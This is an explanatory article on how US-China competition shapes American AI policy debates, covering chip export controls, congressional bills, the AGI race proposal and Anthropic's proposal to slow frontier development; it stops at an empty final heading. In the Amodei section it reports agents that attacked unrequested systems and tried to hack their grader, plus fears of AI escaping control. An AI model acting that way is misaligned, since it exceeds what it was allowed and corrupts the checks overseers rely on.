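# Competition with China as an argument for and against AI safety policy in the United States

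## The China argument and the institutions behind it

Competition with China is one of the most common reasons American politicians give for their positions on artificial intelligence (AI). The China argument is the claim that the United States should adopt or reject an AI policy because of its effect on that competition. Nearly everyone who makes it starts from the premise that the United States must not fall behind China in AI. People have used that premise to argue for both tighter and looser trade rules, and for both more and less oversight of AI companies.

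People use the argument to defend denial, which means keeping advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and the secrets of American AI models from China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Washington conference that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". People also use the argument to defend racing, which means speeding up American AI development so that China does not get ahead. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at the same conference that beating China must come before efforts to regulate AI safety.

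The premise is harder to use as an argument for restraint, which means slowing or limiting the development of the most capable AI, or attaching binding safety conditions to it, at home or by agreement with China. Someone who fears falling behind can still favour restraint if they believe that an AI system nobody can control would harm the United States whichever country built it. No speaker Axios quoted from the conference argued for restraint. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, came closest. She said the American effort would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust the country's safety framework, but added that stronger governance need not mean more regulation. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concluded of the premise that "you can use it to support almost any position".

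Many politicians want both to deny China advanced chips and to race ahead of it in AI. A government can widen its lead by speeding up its own development or by slowing its rival's. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, spoke at a forum in March 2026 of the fight to "win the AI race first". He also sponsors the GAIN AI Act, which would make companies offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them and obtain a licence for sales to "countries of concern" (Munis, 2026, *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*). In November 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, combined the two aims in a single statement. He said that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that a new rule to that effect would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes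 Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

The two aims conflict over chip sales. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, told the Axios conference that he measures success against China by market share, and by that measure every American chip sold abroad is a gain, even one sold in China. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, said in Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* that the United States can try either to prevent China from developing the technology or to make China depend on the American version.

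The same article describes politicians using the argument for a range of policies. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, cited competition with China to argue for faster broadband permits, and his Kentucky colleague Andy Barr cited it to argue for more coal power. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to attack the Trump administration for letting some chips go to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepted that the competition is real but objected that people use it "to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits. One of his examples was preemption, in which a federal law or order would override state laws on AI.

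### Chips and export controls

Denial centres on chips because developers cannot build a leading AI model without them. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running in parallel, often for weeks, and running the finished model for users takes more chips. Chips are harder to move across borders than ideas or software because they are physical goods, and few countries can supply the best ones. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design leading AI chips, factories in Taiwan make many of them, and South Korean firms supply advanced memory. The Netherlands and Japan produce key chipmaking equipment, which is why members of both parties want those two allies to match American restrictions, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). In testimony to Congress summarised under the title *Protecting the Foundation*,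 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called controls on chips and equipment one of Washington's most powerful tools in this competition.

Export controls are US rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on the licences. It can target buyers or technologies. It targets buyers through the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people whose activities may conflict with US security or foreign policy; a supplier needs a licence to sell them controlled goods. The first Trump administration mostly targeted buyers, for instance by listing the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The weakness of this approach is that a listing covers only the named company and its named subsidiaries, as the Congressional Research Service's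 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains. After Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed business with American suppliers.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved to controlling the technology itself, restricting exports of advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to any buyer in China. The rule also covered some goods made outside the United States with American technology. BIS summarised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

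Export rules for chips need a threshold, and companies design chips to stay below it. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, in which data moved between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS began to count a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

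The second Trump administration has tightened some controls and loosened others. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. That December the president said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, again in return for payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licence applications for such chips. Under its conditions, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a chip that it ships to customers for use in the United States.

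Buyers who cannot get a licence can smuggle chips or use them remotely. Munis reported that a co-founder of the hardware maker Supermicro faced charges in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies can rent time on chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre, and for years the controls on physical shipments did not cover this. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, described a case that may involve both smuggling and remote access. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

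Days later BIS issued a rule on remote access, with the stated aim of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing power above a set amount to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

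The Megaspeed affair also showed that, inside the government, the goal of denying China technology conflicts with diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing during a trade truce, and said he understood both sides.

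Whether denial works is disputed. The think tank CSIS, in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, judges that the controls have made limited progress towards constraining Chinese AI and have clearly sped up China's drive to make its own chips. This finding helps the case for selling to China, but less than it seems to, because China adopted a national policy to build a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, and would have pursued it anyway.

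### The Select Committee and the USCC

Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee, a House panel that studies strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and is where the China argument is most visible in Congress. The House created it on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations* (Chivvis and Miller, 2023) reports that 146 Democrats voted in favour and that all 65 opponents were Democrats, who worried that the committee would become partisan.

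The U.S. House Select Committee on the CCP cannot send bills to the full House. Under *H. Res. 11* (2023), it may only investigate, hold hearings and submit recommendations to the standing committees, which handle legislation. It still has real influence. Its chair can issue subpoenas under the *Rules of the Select Committee*, and its staff draft bills for members to introduce elsewhere. Chivvis and Miller found that many of its 2023 recommendations on Taiwan and military readiness went into that year's versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. On AI, the committee has concentrated on denying China access to American technology. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) describes an investigation the committee published in November 2026 into how China obtains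 American chip technology by purchase, smuggling and fraud.

Ro Khanna of California replaced Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois as the committee's senior Democrat in January 2026, as Moolenaar announced in a Select Committee on the CCP statement (2026), *Moolenaar*. Democrats won the House in November 2026, CBS News reported in *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, which will change the weight of his post and Moolenaar's if the committee survives. It lapses unless the new House renews it in January. Meeks wants to bring its work under the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk, in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel want to keep the committee with a new mandate. Their proposals, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China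 Select Committee*, include rebuilding American industry and seeking "a workable path to cooperation" with China, the second of which is far from the committee's present tone.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is older and designed to be less partisan. Congress created it in October 2000, through that year's NDAA, to report annually on the security implications of trade with China. The Democratic and Republican leaders in each chamber each choose three of its twelve commissioners for two-year terms, according to the commission's *Fact Sheet*. The commissioners need not be politicians. For 2026 they chose Randy Schriver, whom the Senate's Republican leader had reappointed, as chair and Mike Kuiken, a Democratic appointee, as vice chair, according to the commission's *Taylor Budowich Appointed to U.S.-China Commission*. The USCC's recommendations are not binding.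 In 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

### How both parties came to the argument

The China argument is older than today's chatbots. Roll Call noted that Cruz warned at a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia could have "grave implications for national security". Few colleagues took up the theme at first. Attention to China in general came before attention to Chinese AI. The first Trump administration tightened controls on chip technology from 2018, and Chivvis and Miller say Congress became much tougher on China in 2019, with the pandemic adding to this a year later. They counted six times as many China bills in the Congress that ended in early 2021 as in the one that began in 2013. The word "China"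 appears 32 times in the NDAA for 2018 and 268 times in the one for 2023.

AI was at first a minor part of the China argument. Kuntz (2024) recounts in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* that House Republicans formed their own China Task Force in May 2020, and that the technology part of its report that September dealt mainly with Chinese 5G networks and named AI in a list of "technologies of tomorrow". Democrats took up the argument once they held the White House. The Biden administration described its export controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest, and the October 2022 rule added AI chips to the restricted technologies. By July 2024 the industry was making the argument too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post of a contest between democratic and authoritarian nations to control AI. In Kuntz's reading,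 American policymakers and developers admit that AI carries risks, but the risk of losing to China almost always seems to outweigh the others.

Electoral incentives also helped the China argument. Chivvis and Miller found that toughness on China appeals to voters of both parties, and that members of Congress who would prefer a softer line tend to keep quiet for fear of looking weak. Most China bills that reached a vote passed with little or no debate. A lopsided vote for a measure with China in its title is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on AI than a similar vote would be of agreement on most other subjects.

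### Bridge or wedge

Safety advocates are people and groups who want policy to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. They disagree about whether the China argument helps them. Some think it unites Republicans and Democrats behind safety measures, while others think it splits the parties or turns one of them against the measures.

If the bridge view is right, Republicans should be more likely to support a safety measure when the case for it is made in terms of China, and some of that support should extend to rules that bind American developers. It would count against the view if Congress passed chip controls on China by wide margins but left American companies as free as before. Votes for chip controls cannot settle the question on their own, since a member can cast one purely to win the race, without considering whether anyone will be able to control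 the resulting AI. It would also count against the view if, in survey experiments, a message about China raised Republican support for safety rules no more than a message that did not mention China.

The wedge view predicts that when a measure would slow American companies, opponents will cite China and potential supporters will drop away. Supporters who change sides when China comes up would be better evidence for this than a failed bill, because bills fail for many reasons and many Republicans dislike regulation whatever China does. Evidence against the wedge view would include Republicans who give China as their reason for supporting binding safety conditions at home or a deal with Beijing, or experiments in which a reminder of Chinese competition does not change support for restraint. Both views could hold for different policies, since denial mainly burdens China while restraint at home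 burdens American developers.

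## What Congress has agreed on and what it has not

Congress has found it much easier to agree on restricting China's access to chip technology than on regulating AI at home. By early December 2026, three bills to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China had backing from senior Republicans and Democrats, and House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act. Federal bills to regulate AI had stalled. Even the chip bills advanced slowly, mainly because Nvidia and the White House resisted tighter limits.

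### The chip bills

An earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed to get into the 2025 defence bill. The other three are candidates for the 2026 bill.

| Bill | Main requirement | Backers include | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to countries of concern | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
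| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of the most capable chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Tom Cotton (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |
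| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment in China; allies get 150 days to align their own rules | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Leaders agreed to add it to the 2026 defence bill |

Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April 2026, with two more Republicans (Cotton and Pete Ricketts) and two more Democrats (Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto). The most capable chips it covers include Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200. The Commerce Department would have to certify that selling other advanced chips to China would not leave American customers short before it could license the sale, which keeps part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. The bill would also speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement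 by the advocacy group FDD Action. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed language against remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

The House version defines the chips it covers partly by how fast they move data, as PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* explains. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to assess how chip exports change the military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities of countries of concern.

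The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills by July 2026 "with significant bipartisan support", according to a news item reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). That month senior senators put the bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that leaders from both parties negotiate before debate on the defence bill. Negotiators weakened two of the bills, cutting the ban on Blackwell-class sales from two years to 18 months. They also dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted equipment in China, so the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission instead, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

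### Why agreement did not become law sooner

The GAIN AI Act also had bipartisan sponsors. Nvidia lobbied against it in 2025 with White House support, and the final defence bill left it out. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. Congress did pass other China measures that year. The Senate approved the same defence bill, which included the bipartisan FIGHT China Act on American investment, by 77 votes to 20, and Trump signed it a day later, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025).

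The president, meanwhile, was loosening export controls on chips. He approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, the same month he signed that bill. Under a rule issued in January, the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, among the buyers. The Defense Department has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military.

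Approved sales may not have been completed. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and lawful, and said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. Still, the quantities involved help explain why members of Congress wanted a say over licences. Chris McGuire, whom FDD Action cites, estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The approved total was less than a third of that number, though the companies had asked for more than 3.4 million.

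Nvidia also uses competition with China to argue against chip controls. Huang has said that keeping the company out of China would surrender the world's largest chip market to Chinese rivals whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do, and he has dismissed fears about military use as overblown. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* relays both claims from the New York Times. A Republican who wanted to side with the president could therefore oppose the chip bills and still claim to be tough on China.

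In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Democrats made the issue part of their case against the president. On 23 September, while Trump was meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Senators Warren, Andy Kim and Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, held a news conference about the meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

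Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July over the war in Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, and planned to attach a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Members who favoured chip controls thus had reasons to vote against a bill that might include them. A wide margin for the final bill would also be a poor measure of support for chip controls, because many members would be voting for military pay and weapons.

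### What changed in November and December 2026

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, gave supporters of the bills a concrete example. In a television interview excerpted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), Moolenaar said the company had obtained more than $12 billion of high-end chips and that investigators were examining whether smugglers had taken them into China. He asked why the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. He also asked whether a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China, had influenced Nvidia's thinking on export controls and, through Nvidia, American policy.

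Huang disputes the central allegations. In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December, he said he did not believe he had given the former executive confidential Nvidia information and had not believed she was a spy. He wrote that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, presented the denials alongside a report from the previous week that Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to the former executive.

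The Commerce Department acted before Congress did. Its 16 November rule on remote access was the first policy response to the affair, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The department also restricted seven Asian companies. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

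Members of both parties disagreed with him. Moolenaar said that only an act of Congress would give companies certainty and keep the controls in place from one administration to the next. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that Warren and several Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee would keep up the pressure even if Trump persuaded other Republicans to lose interest. Talking Points Memo wrote on 24 November that a bill might attract a veto-proof majority of two-thirds in each chamber, though no vote had tested this. By then, Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump vouched for him. His return led to further calls for tighter limits (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

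On 3 December Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He told its chair, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the law. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Three days before Huang's appearance, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for American audits. The Chip Security Act would make a similar measure compulsory.

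Scott's support mattered more than the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, noted that he had not publicly backed the chip bills until that day. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to enter the defence package. As of 4 December, leaders had yet to release the final text but hoped to within days, and neither chamber had passed it.

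Trump had not said whether he supported the three bills, but Republican sponsors have tried to make them easy for him to accept. Banks presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way "to reinforce President Trump's policy", since the administration already bars sales of Blackwell chips to China. The bill would also let Congress stop sales of chips like the H200, which Trump chose to allow. Republicans who vote for it would be limiting a president of their own party, so their support is more informative than a vote for one of the many China bills that carry no political risk for members.

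### The reasons members gave

The sponsors' stated reasons concern competition with China and have little to do with AI safety. Banks said that the winner of the country's AI race with the Chinese Communist Party would determine "the future of global military superiority", and that he wanted "continued American AI dominance", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). His bill would require the administration to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning that race. Cotton is concerned that China could gain a military or economic advantage.

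Advocates of AI regulation have adopted the same language. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, endorsed all three bills. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the group's president, Brad Carson, argued that American leadership was at risk if China could get the best chips and equipment. His statement did not mention the danger of losing control of AI. The group may have judged, perhaps correctly, that arguing from competition with China was the way to win votes, but Carson did not explain in the statement why American AI companies might need oversight as well.

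At the December hearing, Warren said Congress needed "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then set that issue aside, saying that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Scott, who opened the hearing by insisting that losing the AI race was "not an option", said the committee was "of one mind" on national security. Both speeches are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The two senators can support the same chip bills without agreeing on whether American companies should slow down.

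Members of Congress may back chip controls to help the United States win the AI race, weaken the Chinese military, punish Nvidia or embarrass the administration, so it is hard to infer their views on AI safety from their votes. Some may also hope that a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful, but the bills would not require developers to use the time that way.

Beijing's response matters for any restraint that depends on an agreement between the two countries. After senators added the bills to their defence package in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint is a reason to doubt that the United States can always deny China chips and cooperate with it at the same time, though it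 does not prove that chip controls would prevent talks on safety.

### A safety debate inside a China hearing

The risk of losing control of advanced AI did come up in June 2025, at a Select Committee hearing on the AI race. The setting favoured the bridge view, because the hearing included Republicans who already cared about China. Members of both parties agreed that the United States had to lead. Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, warned of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI" and said the "nightmare scenario" should wake Congress up. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

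Two witnesses offered an argument that could appeal to both camps. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that sensible federal safeguards now could prevent an overreaction later. He blamed such an overreaction for the country's shortage of nuclear power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that an accident or misuse without a federal framework in place would lead to "really extreme overregulation". On this argument, modest safety regulation helps the United States stay ahead.

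Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought members did have to choose between safety and speed. He told the witnesses that the two seemed to him "conflicting values" and asked how much pursuing safety might reduce the chance of winning. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, replied that he worried more about the United States going too slowly. He suspected that China was having no comparable debate about the risks. Fox Business reported the exchanges in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

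The hearing gives each view some support. Discussing China brought safety to the attention of Republicans who might not otherwise have discussed it. But Johnson's question focused on how safety could set the United States back in the race, as the wedge view predicts, and Beall and Clark defended safeguards largely by promising light regulation. That defence works for a federal framework or for testing, but it would be much harder to use for a measure meant to slow American development.

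### State laws and the limits of the China argument

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium said that a patchwork of state laws was holding back American companies in competition with China, the Daily Herald reported. Lutnick called eliminating state AI laws a matter of national security, according to StateScoop. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, its most lopsided recorded vote on AI regulation.

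That total exaggerates the opposition. Cruz, who led the Senate effort, had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that included protections for children and for a Tennessee law against using AI to copy artists' voices without consent. Blackburn withdrew and joined Democrats in an amendment to strike the whole provision, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had stayed, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Many of the 99 were probably abandoning a provision that had already lost, so the vote does not show that nearly every senator rejected the argument about China.

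A handful of Republicans had decided the outcome, mostly for domestic reasons. CalMatters (2025) reported that they feared the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfakes spread. Blackburn said it could allow large technology companies "to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, led opposition from outside Congress.

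The episode counts against a strong form of the wedge view, in which mentioning China is enough to keep Republicans united against regulation. It offers little support for the bridge view, because the Republicans who defended state laws cited harms to children, workers and artists and did not argue that regulation would help the United States against China. Keeping state laws in place is also a weaker restraint than federal limits on the most capable models.

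Congress has since had trouble agreeing on federal rules. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September 2026, but this supports the wedge view only if they acted out of concern about China. Other federal technology bills have stalled over disputes with no visible connection to China. In June, the House advanced a package on children's online safety that lacked Senate support, largely because it left out a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to protect users from harm. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes that dispute and the continuing work of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader AI bill.

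Measures against specific harms have done better. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). The act's appeal does not depend on China, and it would not limit how powerful companies can make their AI systems.

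## Two tests: the 2024 call for an AGI project and the 2026 call to slow down

Two proposals addressed how fast American companies should develop the most capable AI, which the chip bills do not settle. Both relied on competition with China as an argument. In November 2024 the USCC called for a government programme to reach AGI first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down, and asked Washington to tighten chip controls so that the United States could do so without losing its lead.

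### The commission's AGI project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made 32 recommendations to Congress in its annual report of 19 November 2024. The first was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) sets a high bar for AGI: a system must at least equal people in every kind of thinking, and beat even the cleverest of them at any task.

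The programme would have relied heavily on private companies. The commission wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies, according to The Washington Times (2024). It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX rating", a defence designation that would give it first priority for funding and resources, as the government technology site MeriTalk explained.

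Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He also made a broader case for the project, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts.

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the commission's report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. In 793 pages he counted only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages that recommended an American race. The commission cited Beijing's wish to lead the world in AI, but Lovely objected that a country can want a leading AI industry without trying to build AGI. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he thought only a little more ambitious than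 ordinary market forecasts. He also listed technical errors, including references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. His most serious objection on safety grounds was that the commission had called for a race without any plan for controlling what the winner would build.

The best reply to Lovely is that public documents are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately intend, and a plan from 2017 is an especially poor one because views of AI have changed so much since. The commission's technical errors, such as muddled product names, do not refute its main point either, since AGI could still matter enormously. Helberg's broader reason does not depend on whether China is racing, since the United States would have a motive to hurry if the first country to reach AGI gained a decisive advantage. But an openly declared American race could persuade China to start one. Chinese models have since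 come close to the best American ones, but that is better evidence of China's ability than of what its leaders were planning in 2024.

The recommendation did not lead to a comparable push in Congress. In February 2025, Axios introduced an interview with the commissioners Randy Schriver and Mike Kuiken by describing a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little intention of regulating AI (Axios, 2025). Yet the measures closest to becoming law in December 2026 were the chip bills, which would not create a state AGI project. Helberg joined the State Department as an under secretary. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he described China's approach to AI as state-led. But the programme his commission had proposed would also have depended on federal money.

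The episode shows that people chosen by both parties could agree on racing. It is weaker evidence of how the China argument affects politicians in general, because the commission's job is to look for security risks from China, and its members were likely to see AI in those terms from the start.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei was an unusual person to call for a slowdown, because he had long argued for American leadership. In an earlier paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic credited export controls with helping democracies gain a substantial lead in computing power and urged the United States not to squander that lead.

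Amodei published his new proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

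He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law made such cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only giving companies enough time to make each model safe.

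*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei also urged Washington to bar sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, pursue smugglers, and limit the remote use of foreign data centres. He also wanted action against Chinese companies suspected of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

These demands bear on the slowdown because they would affect the size of the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei held that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of Chinese projects. If they were nine months ahead, for example, they could spend nine extra months on safety before a Chinese rival caught up. Denying China chips would slow its developers and so give American companies more time. On this reasoning, someone who fears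 China has grounds to support both denying it chips and a limited slowdown.

Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control of AI, and that China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily if it avoided that risk. Bauschard's objection that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese state is therefore not quite fair. Bauschard has a stronger point when he asks what a "lead" consists of, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or drones. A plan that lets companies slow down by the length of their lead needs some way to measure it.

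The lead may also be too short. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so by his own rule the United States would need to be that far ahead, or China would have to slow down too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the research group AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years and that the American lead is far shorter. He concluded that safety probably requires a deal with China.

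Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reached a more hopeful answer by measuring the lead in computing power. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argued that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and this advantage grows as AI gets better at research. On this view, American companies could slow down now and still have the means to stay ahead. However, the argument depends on successfully denying China computing power, and Parrack discusses the failure of export controls as one of the main objections.

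### How Washington responded

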